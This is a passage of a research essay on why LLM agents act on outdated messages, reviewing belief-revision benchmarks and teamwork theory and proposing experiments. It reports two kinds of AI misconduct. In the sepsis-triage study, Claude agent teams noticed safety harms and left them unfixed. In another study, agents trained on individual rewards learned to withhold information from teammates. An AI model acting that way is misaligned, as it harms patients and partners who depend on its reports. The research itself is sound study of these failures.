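Here *C* means that the fact changes between the message and the action, *N* means that no news of the change reaches the receiver in time, and *A* means that the receiver acts as if the message were still accurate and makes a mistake. Suppose 10 percent of the messages agents rely on become outdated, news of half of those changes doesn't arrive in time, and the receiver makes a mistake in 80 percent of the cases where it doesn't. The rate is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4 percent. An experiment in which the fact always changes sets P(*C*) to 1 and measures the other two probabilities.

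Ada and Ben's meeting would make a suitable task. In round 2, Ben's agent reports that Thursday at three is free, and the software confirms this against the calendar. In round 4, the software fills the slot. In round 8, Ada's agent has to book the room or decline. The experiment would need three versions:

- Nothing changes, and booking is correct.
- The slot fills up, and the software tells Ben's agent.
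- The slot fills up, but Ben's agent can find out only by opening the calendar again.

The version without a change is necessary because an agent could score perfectly on the other two by never booking anything. It also shows how often agents ask when they don't need to. Comparing the other two versions would help distinguish a sender that doesn't pass on news from one that has no news.

For each run with a change, the software would log whether the receiver asked, whether it learned of the change before acting and whether it acted correctly. The main outcomes would then be easy to tell apart:

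| Did the receiver ask? | Did news arrive in time? | Was the action correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Failure caused by an outdated message |
| Yes | No | No | Failure after an unsuccessful attempt to check |
| Yes or no | Yes | No | Correction ignored |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Successful re-confirmation, if the news was the reply |
| No | Yes | Yes | Successful correction by the sender |

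Since the software controls the calendar, it can distinguish false messages from outdated ones. A person or model would still have to decide which messages count as asking, and that takes careful definitions. When three of the MAST annotators first labeled the same five transcripts, their agreement (kappa) was 0.24. It rose to 0.88 after they rewrote the definitions over several rounds.

Measuring how common the problem is requires logs that show whether an agent asked about the particular fact that changed. Counting messages wouldn't be enough. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* tested which signals predict a merge conflict between agents, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple counts, such as the number of messages, scored 0.51 to 0.53, while a language model's assessment of how the agents had coordinated scored 0.68. General signs of caution don't help much either,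 because Liu and colleagues found some kind of checking in over 95 percent of Silo-Bench runs, whether or not the run succeeded.

The experimenter should also vary how many rounds remain after the change, since agents near a deadline may have too few left to ask for an update. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) uses a criterion from the theory of distributed computing, under which agents need to coordinate when new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. The task should therefore involve messages like "Nobody has booked the room", which can become false, rather than "Ben has read the report", which stays true.

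Introducing changes deliberately would also reduce the number of runs needed. If failures occurred in 1.3 percent of ordinary runs, a researcher would need about 2,000 runs to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point, and fifty runs could easily contain no failures. If every run includes a change, 200 runs are enough to estimate the failure rate in those runs to within about seven percentage points.

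The experiment can't measure P(*C*), the chance that a fact changes in ordinary use. To estimate it, researchers would need logs from working systems and a history of whatever the messages describe. For example, if a calendar records when each entry was made, researchers could tell which of an agent's bookings relied on a slot that had already been taken.

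## Can a model tell that information has expired?

An agent that doesn't suspect a change has no reason to ask about one. Avoiding an outdated message takes three steps, and a model can manage one of them and fail at the next. In Ada and Ben's case, they are:

- Noticing: by 14:00, Ada's agent recognizes that Ben's slot may have filled since 9:00, although no message mentions a change.
- Revising: on reading that Ben is seeing a client on Thursday afternoon, it concludes that Ben is no longer free at three.
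- Acting: having reached that conclusion, it doesn't book the room.

Kyle and Dorothy failed at the noticing step, because neither considered in their final reasoning that the other's plans might have changed. Researchers have tested all three steps, but mostly with a single model that answers a user or reads stored notes.

### Noticing that time has passed

Unless the harness puts times into its context, a model can't tell whether a question arrived three seconds or three months after the previous message. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether models use these times when they have them. Its dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations between a user and an assistant in 76 settings. In some settings the information rarely changes, such as an airline's baggage rules, and in others it changes by the second, such as stock market orders. In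 a typical conversation, the assistant has already looked something up with a tool, and the user's last question depends on the result. The assistant can answer from the old result or call the tool again.

Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last question. The gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in fast-changing settings, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in slow-changing ones. At least five people judged each version, either choosing between answering directly and calling the tool or saying which way they leaned. The researchers kept only the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed, so the test leaves out the cases that people found hard.

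Models saw the conversations either without times or with a date and time at the start of every message. The score gives equal weight to two kinds of case:

alignment = ½ × (share of "call the tool" cases where the model called it + share of "answer directly" cases where it didn't)

A model that guesses, always calls the tool or never calls it scores about 50 percent. Among 18 models, the best score was just over 55 percent without timestamps, and no model scored above 65 percent with them. With timestamps, most models called the tool more often whether or not people thought the old result was good enough, so they didn't get much better at identifying which information was likely to have changed. Calculating the elapsed time doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because stating it outright ("2 minutes passed") improved scores by 4 points at most.

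Models also called the tool more often in longer conversations, even among those with similar time gaps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models roughly judge the age of information by the number of turns. That method fails when a conversation pauses. The five hours between Ben's message and Ada's booking add no turns, so the message would still seem recent.

Extra reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning traces and used more general words about time in 9 to 16 percent. Reminding models that time had passed and that the environment might change had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models.

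Training worked better. The researchers trained five open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to favor whichever of two responses people preferred. All five improved greatly, even in settings they weren't trained on. Small models can therefore learn when to look something up again, though nobody tested whether training also makes them more likely to write to a partner.

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), newer models did check the time. The researchers gave agents a conversation in which a user had booked an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and noted how to prepare for it. The user then returned and asked for help planning the evening. The researchers kept the records and the question the same but set the clock to before or after the appointment. When the question didn't include the date, agents reliably called a clock tool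 to find it.

This task gives the agent more help in recognizing expired information than most conversations between agents do. The agent had a clock tool, and the appointment's date showed exactly when the preparation notes would stop being useful. "Ben is free on Thursday at three" doesn't show when it will expire, since the slot could fill at any moment before Thursday. Dorothy's refusal to pair with Kyle didn't mention a time at all.

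### Revising a belief when evidence arrives

Sometimes new text in the context implies that an earlier fact has changed without mentioning that fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the user clearly can't cycle to work for now.

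The researchers placed the two conversations in a long history of mostly unrelated chat, up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then tested each scenario with three separate questions, for a total of 1,200:

| Probe | Question in the cycling scenario | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognizes that the injury has interrupted the habit |
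| Premise resistance | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Challenges the assumption |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests another way to travel |

The paper reports separate results for two types of scenario. In one type, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a Portland apartment. In the other, a change in one fact affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. This table averages the two types:

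| Model | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
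| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Models did worst on questions worded as if the old fact were still true. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually gave the right answer when asked directly, challenged the assumption only 22 percent of the time. Instructions to agents often contain assumptions like this. If Ada writes "Book a room for my Thursday meeting with Ben", she assumes that Ben can still come.

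Some of the expected conclusions are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who had settled in Portland later finds that a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, has crawled into their boot. The model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on vacation. Such doubts probably don't explain most of the failures, because GPT-5.4 scored only 35 percent on state resolution even in the easier type of scenario. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgments 95.8 percent of the time.

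Models can also fail when a correction is explicit. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a model has to list every explanation that fits the evidence so far. In one of its two tasks, the model has to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Suppose the model is told that 3, 8, 1 follows the rule. The rule then can't be "the numbers are in ascending order", but it could still be "the sum is greater than 10". If a later message corrects this and says that 3, 8, 1 doesn't follow the rule, the model has to drop the second explanation and restore the first. The other task is similar but involves faults in an electrical circuit.

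The table shows how often models failed to revise their list correctly after a correction:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, circuits | Qwen3.5-9B, rules | Qwen3.5-9B, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 98.0% | 98.0% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Prompt on tracking evidence | 80.0% | 87.9% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Training on the same task | 2.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 15.9% |
| Training on the other task | 74.0% | 28.3% | 34.0% | 21.4% |

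Xu and colleagues ran each example several times and counted it as a failure if any run failed, so these rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt, but comparing the methods is still informative. The prompt told models to re-evaluate every explanation after a correction, yet it made the newer model slightly worse. The training used reinforcement learning to reward a model according to how closely its list matched the correct one. This training reduced failure rates by an average of 70.9 percent across both models and all the failures the benchmark measures.

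Without training, models failed more often when more turns separated the original error from its correction. This could matter for agents that exchange many other messages before a correction arrives. BeliefTrack also measures the opposite mistake, which is changing the list when new evidence only repeats what the model already knows. Qwen3.5-9B did this in 47 percent of the rule examples. Agents that change their minds too easily are also unreliable. For example, Douglas and Stephen dropped a valid plan because of Jeremy's false message.

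Agents can even overlook information they have just received. In an example from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), an agent looking for a knife moves to a table and receives a description that includes one. It then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and searches a drawer. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such oversights appeared in 20 percent of failed attempts by an agent that relied on prompting alone and in 70 to 77 percent of failed attempts by agents trained on the tasks. They appeared in 7 to 10 percent of successful attempts.

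The researchers added a yes-or-no question at different points in 100 such cases and measured whether the model leaned toward the right answer, to find out what went wrong. The trained agents leaned only slightly either way before an action. They leaned strongly toward the wrong answer after the action but before seeing its result. Seeing the result moved them only part of the way back. The researchers use the term "belief inertia" for this tendency of an agent's expectations to outweigh what it observes.

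Their remedy has the agent estimate what its last action should have revealed, check this against what it observed, and update a written description of its surroundings before each new action. The gains were modest for the larger model, DeepSeek V3.2. When it already reasoned before acting, the added steps raised its success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 47.6 to 49.8 percent. Some small trained models gained far more. Qwen2.5-3B went from 13.7 to 45.3 percent on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

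### Acting on the revised belief

A model can recognize a change and still give an answer that ignores it. In STALE, Qwen3.5-27B recognized that a fact was outdated in 59 percent of scenarios when asked directly, but took the change into account in only 31 percent of its practical suggestions.

The same gap appeared in the appointment study. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, then told the user to prepare for it anyway. Including the current date in the request reduced this error. Stating that the appointment's date had passed eliminated it, so the agents could act on that conclusion when the software supplied it.

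Many agents that stopped treating the appointment as upcoming assumed instead that the user had attended, although the user might have missed or rescheduled it. Su and colleagues wanted agents to treat the outcome as unknown. Ada's agent faces a similar problem, because five hours of silence don't show whether Ben's slot is taken. *MEME*, a benchmark by Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, tests for this kind of uncertainty with a task called "Absence", in which an answer that used to be valid may no longer be.

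An outdated statement can mislead a model even when the correction is also in the context. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. In one version, the newest answer to a question appeared with three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements. This change lowered accuracy on the same 74 questions from 100 to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer.

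Age may not be the only reason models gave the old answers. The benchmark's newer statements are often false in the real world. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training. Agents are unlikely to have this problem with Ben's calendar, which isn't in any model's training data.

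A conclusion can also remain after the fact it came from is corrected. Suppose Ada's agent reads that Ben is free and writes "Meeting on Thursday at three" in its plan. Correcting the statement about Ben doesn't remove the meeting from the plan. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this effect in stored memory. After a fact had been corrected, accuracy was 90.7 percent if an outdated conclusion remained and 99.6 percent if the researchers removed it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the latest value from memory in 55 difficult episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

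Checking an answer before sending it may not catch these errors, because an answer can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) gives the example of a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. The draft answer suggests activities suited to Seattle but never says that the user lives there, so a check of its individual claims finds nothing wrong. Ada's booking request similarly gives a room, a time and five guests but never says that Ben is free.

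When Sun and He asked GPT-5.5 to find outdated assumptions in answers to open-ended questions, it found 38 percent of them. Giving it examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the figure to 13 percent. Their own system first lists facts about the user that have changed, then checks whether the draft fits each current value. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the system scored 73.6 percent on STALE, compared with 68.6 percent for an earlier version. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls scored 69.2 percent, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The system did not improve results on a harder set of 120 scenarios that Claude wrote for the study.

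### What is missing in a silent conversation?

All these tests give the model some sign that a fact has changed or might have changed, though in the TicToc conversations it is only a timestamp:

| Study | Sign of a possible change | Newest models in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Times on messages | o3, o4-mini, Qwen3 |
| Su and colleagues | A clock and a dated appointment | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5 |
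| Chao and colleagues | A later remark that implies the change | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | An explicit correction | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Wang and colleagues | A direct observation | DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-1.7B |
| Poikarayil and colleagues | A newer statement | Qwen3-14B |
| Sun and He | A later remark that implies the change | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 |

At 14:00, Ada's agent has at most the times of its messages to suggest that its information has expired. It has received no new information that would prompt it to revise, so the evidence on revising and acting doesn't explain why it books the room. That evidence is more useful for predicting what would happen if the agent asked and Ben's agent replied. Ada's agent would then have new information alongside an old statement, and several of these models would sometimes still follow the old statement.

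One experiment comes closer to a silent conversation, and some of its tasks involve booking a meeting room. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a stored note and asked them to choose among three actions. When the prompt contained no current information, the models followed an outdated note 92 to 100 percent of the time and an accurate note 94 to 100 percent of the time, as expected if they could not tell the two apart. Letting the largest model reason first left its rate at 100 percent.

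Following the note was the models' best option because they couldn't ask anyone or check a calendar, so these figures don't show poor judgment. A better test of whether models notice that information may have expired would include "ask first" among the choices and vary how likely the fact was to have changed.

In other tasks, the prompt also included the correct value, such as a calendar entry for the right room. The three larger models then ignored a plain outdated note, and the smallest followed it 19 percent of the time. When the researchers made the note look current, for instance by dating it later than the calendar entry, the largest model followed it every time. Agents could create this problem themselves if, for example, Ada's agent receives a correction at 11:05 but writes "Ben is free on Thursday" in a summary at 13:00, which gives the outdated statement the later timestamp.

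Hu and Ramachandran also tested whether it matters where the outdated information seems to come from. They presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message, again with the correct value available:

| Model | Followed as a memory | Followed as a document | Followed as an earlier message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7% | 61.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 0.9% |
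| Qwen3-4B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Models relied least on the earlier message, so when a correction is present, results from stored memory may overstate the problem in dialogue. The researchers didn't run this comparison with the correct value missing, as it is for Ada's agent.

None of these studies tests the strongest models available in December 2026. The most recent evidence comes from Su and colleagues, whose models include DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from Sun and He. Stronger models may well revise their beliefs more reliably, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than its smaller relative in STALE. But even a model that reads more carefully can't find a change that nobody has mentioned. To recognize that a fact like Ben's availability may have changed, it has to estimate how quickly such facts tend to change. The only large test of that judgment among these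 studies, by Cheng and colleagues, used models from 2025 or earlier.

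## Why does neither agent ask again?

After Kyle and Dorothy turned each other down, one message from either could have repaired the mistake. If Kyle had written "I'm free after all. Are you?", it would have corrected its own outdated refusal and asked whether Dorothy's still held. An explanation has to cover both why neither agent reported that its own situation had changed and why neither asked about the other's. Nobody has tested the reasons experimentally, and most of the explanations below are conjecture.

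### Trust in the refusal

Grötschla and colleagues attribute the failure to "persistent trust" in what neighbors have said. If Kyle was sure that Dorothy had a partner, it would have had no reason to ask or to tell Dorothy that it was free again.

Both agents' final reasoning fits this interpretation, since each counted the other as unavailable. Agents in other transcripts also generally accepted what their neighbors told them, including false claims about the network. But agents that accept a message don't always keep relying on it. Douglas and Stephen, for example, trusted Jeremy's new message over the older ones.

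The trust would also have to be very strong. AgentsNet doesn't penalize agents for sending messages, so even a small chance that Dorothy was free was reason enough to send one. Either Kyle was almost certain that Dorothy was taken, or it never considered whether Dorothy might be free. The second possibility would fit the evidence that models are poor at judging when information needs checking.

A researcher could investigate by copying Kyle's context after each round and asking the copy how likely Dorothy was to be free. The copy's answer wouldn't enter the real conversation. An estimate near zero would point to trust. If the copy put the chance at 40 percent and Kyle still didn't write, something other than trust kept Kyle silent.

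### Other explanations

The agents may not have asked again because both refusals ended with "Hope you find a partner soon!", and a line like that usually closes the topic in human conversation. Models learn from a lot of human conversation, but there is no direct evidence that this affected Kyle or Dorothy.

The agents may have taken silence to mean that nothing had changed. They could write in every round, so Kyle might have expected Dorothy to tell it if Dorothy became free. A loosely similar case occurred in a coloring run with o4-mini, where an agent named Henry collected numbers from its neighbors to decide who would choose a group first. Richard opted out, and Henry assumed that Richard didn't come before it in the order. This is weak evidence, because Henry was filling in a missing answer, not relying on an old one.

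The instructions also made messages optional. We don't know how much this mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kayla worked under the same rules and still warned two neighbors unprompted.

Neighbors that kept writing may have drawn an agent's attention away from those that had stopped. A silent neighbor adds nothing to the agent's context, and its last message moves further back as others write. Kyle had three neighbors besides Dorothy.

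Finally, the agents may have reviewed their neighbors only when the software asked for an answer, and by then they couldn't send another message. This can't fully explain why they didn't ask again earlier, since the instructions described the final question from the start.

Each explanation suggests a change to the experiment:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
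|---|---|---|
| Trust in the refusal | Tell agents that announced pairings often fall through | More agents write again to a neighbor that refused |
| The refusal closed the topic | Replace the good wishes with "not at the moment" | More agents return to the topic |
| Silence seemed to mean "no change" | Tell agents that neighbors report changes only when asked | More agents ask |
| Messages were optional | Require a message to every neighbor in every round | More agents report that they are free again |
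| Active neighbors drew attention away | Show each silent neighbor's last message again in every round | More agents write to silent neighbors |
| The final question came too late | Ask it once before the last round of messages | Agents that answer "None" write to a neighbor before answering again |

These tests overlap. Showing Dorothy's refusal again, for example, might also prompt Kyle to doubt it. Several explanations could also be true at once.

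An experimenter could start every run from a prepared history in which two neighbors have refused each other and both have since lost their other prospects. Waiting for the failure to occur naturally would be slow, because Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved 75 percent of its matching runs. The main measure would be the share of agents that write to the neighbor that refused them while there is still time for a reply. If a change raised that share from 20 to 40 percent, about 80 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect it.

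### Who should have written?

Older research on teamwork offers an answer. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, A and B, who travel in convoy, with A leading until B knows his way home. Suppose each driver merely intends to do his part as long as the other does. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on, which breaks up the convoy although neither driver wanted to leave it.

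Their solution is a stronger kind of commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they meet these conditions:

- They mutually believe that they haven't reached the goal yet. Mutual belief means that both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on.
- They mutually believe that both want to reach it.
- They mutually believe that each has it as at least a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that it is impossible or that the reason for it is gone.

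An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately found that the goal is complete or impossible and wants its partner to know. An agent can therefore stop working toward a joint goal by itself, but it has to tell its partner.

In return, its partner doesn't have to keep checking. Levesque and colleagues argue that the partner can reasonably carry on because it can count on being told if its work becomes pointless. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) similarly describes joint activity as imposing a burden that agents accept in exchange for protection against certain failures and misunderstandings.

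Not asking again can therefore be sensible if partners report changes. Kyle and Dorothy each behaved as if the other would report a change, but neither reported its own.

*Task-Oriented Dialogue as a Consequence of Joint Activity* argues that speakers confirm things and ask for clarification because they jointly intend to complete a task. A question helps only if the partner replies, though, and agents in CooperBench sometimes left questions unanswered.

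If Ada's and Ben's agents had agreed on a meeting for Thursday at three and Ben's agent had then booked the client for that time, Ben's agent would have had a duty to tell Ada's agent that the meeting was no longer possible. Ben's agent has no such duty if it only reported that Ben was free, because a report is not an agreement. The duty also does not cover news that Ben's agent never received, as when Ben accepts the client by phone.

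### What did Kyle and Dorothy owe each other?

Kyle and Dorothy had no joint commitment to pair. Even if they had agreed to pair at the start, the refusals would have fulfilled the duty to tell the other that the pairing was off.

The theory has no rule for a goal that becomes possible again after both agents have given it up. Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that an agent never changes its mind after concluding that a goal is unachievable, but Kyle and Dorothy's failure depended on such a change.

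Any duty to report becoming free must therefore come from the task that all eight agents shared, but even a joint commitment to a valid matching wouldn't quite create that duty. Under the 1990 definition, agents must report that the joint goal is complete or impossible. When Kyle lost Timothy as a partner, a valid matching was still possible but not yet complete.

Two years after *Teamwork*, Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions*, proposed a more flexible scheme. It separates commitments from conventions, which are rules for reconsidering a commitment and telling others about the decision. In one of the paper's sample conventions, an agent that drops a commitment because it can no longer fulfill it has two duties:

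- It informs agents with strongly related commitments, meaning that one can't succeed without the other.
- It informs agents with weakly related commitments if it can spare the messages.

Kyle had committed to pair with Timothy. When that plan failed, it mattered to Dorothy, because "None" is a correct answer only if all of Dorothy's neighbors are taken. The dependency was strong if Dorothy could learn this only from Kyle, and weak if Timothy could have told Dorothy instead. Kyle should have written in either case, since it could send messages without penalty. By the same reasoning, when Dorothy's own plan failed, it should have told Kyle.

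AgentsNet's instructions contain no such convention. They let each agent decide what to share and what to ask for, so Kyle and Dorothy didn't break any rule they were given.

The agents may not have treated the task as shared. Jennings distinguishes identical goals from parallel ones. Two people who both want to cook spaghetti have identical goals and can work as a team, but if each wants to eat it, their goals are parallel and they may compete. "Hope you find a partner soon!" sounds as if each agent was searching for itself, and an agent with that view would have had little reason to keep a former prospect informed. This is conjecture too, but a researcher could test it by telling the agents that a run counts as solved only if the whole network's answer is correct.

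Constantly reconsidering everything would have drawbacks. Jennings describes experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than agents that readily reconsidered them. Careful conventions become more useful when conditions change quickly. Jennings also advises agents to inform only those whom a change is likely to affect, which for Kyle would have meant at most four neighbors.

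### Agents that learn to stay silent

Training can affect whether agents treat information as something to share. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in teams of four using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. In one task, each agent had a private number between 1 and 99, and the team had to list all four in order. Agents worked at their own pace and chose when to send and read messages. The team succeeded if any agent submitted the correct list.

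Teams solved 93 percent of new problems when the researchers rewarded the whole team for a correct list, but only 13 percent when they rewarded each agent for its own list alone. Under the individual reward, sending a number helped only the other agents, and many agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers without sending their own. In the second half of training, 74 percent of the failed teams with this reward included an agent that never sent a message, compared with 13 percent under the shared reward.

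Agents trained with individual rewards even benefited from staying silent. Late in training, those that never wrote were correct 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for those that did. But teams with a silent agent succeeded about 6 percentage points less often than comparable teams.

This incentive doesn't explain Kyle and Dorothy's silence, because sending "I'm free again" would have helped the sender as much as the receiver. It is more relevant to Ben's agent. Once Ben has his client, a correction mostly saves Ada trouble, so an agent trained only to serve Ben might learn not to send one.

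Jha and colleagues also found a link between silence and early interruptions. Their software notified agents when a teammate's message was waiting. The table shows how many agents never sent a message, depending on whether a notice interrupted their first turn:

| Stage of training | Interrupted | Not interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Early, all training methods | 37–42% | 11–13% |
| Late, individual rewards | 54% | 16% |

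Interrupted agents read the incoming message and then spent most of their later turns on the inbox. Many of the agents that stayed silent seem to have meant to write. Late in training with individual rewards, they planned to send their number in 47 percent of their turns, and in only 1 percent they thought they had already sent it. They rarely mentioned the reward, so their silence doesn't seem deliberately selfish.

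This is the best available support for the idea that active partners distract an agent from messages it still needs to send, but it doesn't prove that interruptions cause silence. An agent that thinks longer before acting is more likely to receive a notice during its first turn, and long thinking might also make it less likely to send a message. A stronger test would delay notices in a randomly chosen half of the runs until the agent had sent its first message.

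The study also differs from Kyle and Dorothy's case because its private numbers never changed, so they couldn't become outdated, and its silent agents failed to send a first message rather than a follow-up. The sorting task used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and one training run for each method. The instructions told agents not to keep checking an empty inbox.

A second task, in which agents searched a maze for the exit, is more relevant to trust. Agents told one another which branches they had finished searching, and some of these reports were false. Teams succeeded 61 percent of the time if an agent had read a false report about the branch containing the exit, and 89 percent of the time otherwise. However, the researchers had first trained these agents on examples in which explorers skipped branches that a teammate had reported empty, so the agents' trust may have come from those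 examples. The false reports were also wrong when the agents sent them, so they were not outdated.

### Leaving it to someone else

People in groups sometimes fail to act because each leaves the job to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same behavior in teams of Claude models.

In one of their tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the share of cases it caught showed how far the agents had put safety ahead of cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. The team members couldn't message each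 other directly.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. The Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often, discovered harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found.

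Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. Accounting for testing and discovering harm reduced it to 17, and also accounting for attempts to fix the harm reduced it to 4. Together, the three behaviors explained an estimated 84 percent of the gap. How much each seems to contribute depends on the order in which they are added, but the large final drop suggests that agents often noticed a problem and left it alone. On a second task, building a news recommender, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

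On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. Giving one coder responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any part of it worked better, and was most reliable when combined with a written safety specification. A general duty to report may therefore not be enough to get agents to raise a problem, possibly because coders who never ran the finished program had nothing to report.

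The study concerns safety checks, not outdated messages, and it used only Claude models. Responsibility was also less diffuse in Kyle and Dorothy's case, because each agent was the best source of news about its own situation. But they shared responsibility for making sure that they didn't both end up single, and each could have left that check to the other. An experimenter could test this by making one agent in each pair of neighbors responsible for the check in some runs, and both agents responsible in others. If diffusion of responsibility contributes to the silence, pairs with one responsible agent should get back in touch more often than pairs with two.

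## How much does asking again help?

No published experiment seems to test re-confirmation by itself, so nobody has measured how many mistakes agents avoid by asking whether an earlier message still holds. The closest experiments suggest that extra messages help when they bring new information and leave time to use it, but agents can also confirm each other's mistakes.

### Asking, repeating and acknowledging

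Agents that can only talk have three ways to keep each other's information current:

- An agent can ask before it decides, as Kyle could have done before it answered "None".
- Agents can repeat their status in every round, so that no neighbor has to rely on an old message.
- Agents can require an explicit acknowledgment before they treat anything as agreed. Kyle would then have waited for Timothy's confirmation before telling Dorothy about an agreement.

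Asking takes few messages, but an agent has to think of it, and the reply arrives two rounds after the question. A repeated status arrives after one round and works even if no agent suspects a change, but most repeated statuses contain nothing new.

*Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) argues for acknowledgment. In its opening example, one agent writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another replies "Confirmed", but they have different time zones in mind. Drawing on research into human conversation, the paper argues that people build mutual understanding in steps. One person presents something, the other shows that they have understood it, and either can correct a misunderstanding.

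İnan and colleagues recommend that agents do the same and keep a record of shared commitments, separate from their private beliefs. Information would enter this record only after one agent presented it and the other accepted it. An agent should treat asking for clarification as an action like any other and choose it when its uncertainty about a partner's intent passes a threshold. The researchers don't want agents to spell everything out in advance, because people save effort by leaving things vague when a misunderstanding is easy to repair.

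The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its example also shows that a bare "Confirmed" isn't much use, whereas "Confirmed, 2 PM London time" would have exposed the problem. Even a good acknowledgment establishes only that both agents understood the same thing at the time. Kyle understood Dorothy's refusal, but it later became outdated. A record of accepted statements would still have included the refusal unless Dorothy had a duty to update it.

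### A repaired matching procedure

The following procedure combines repeated statuses with binding acceptances. It is a constructed example, and nobody has tested it with language models. It has these rules for a five-round run:

- An agent is free until it has accepted a proposal or learned that another agent has accepted its own. In every round, free agents write "free" to their neighbors. An agent that has paired reports this once, and its neighbors then stop writing to it.
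- Agents propose in rounds 1 and 4. Each free agent considers the free neighbors whose names come after its own in the alphabet, and proposes to the last of them. If there are none, it waits for proposals.
- Agents answer in rounds 2 and 5. An agent that waited accepts one proposal, choosing the sender whose name comes last. An agent that proposed can't accept anyone else in that round.
- Acceptance is binding, so both agents must name each other in their final answers.

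In round 3, agents only report whether they are free or paired.

Grötschla and colleagues don't give the layout of Kyle and Dorothy's network, so we have to assume some of it. Suppose Dorothy's neighbors are Kyle, Rachel and Timothy, Rachel is also next to Timothy, and Henry is next to Richard. Neither Henry nor Richard is next to Timothy, and the remaining two agents pair with each other.

| Round | What happens |
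|---|---|
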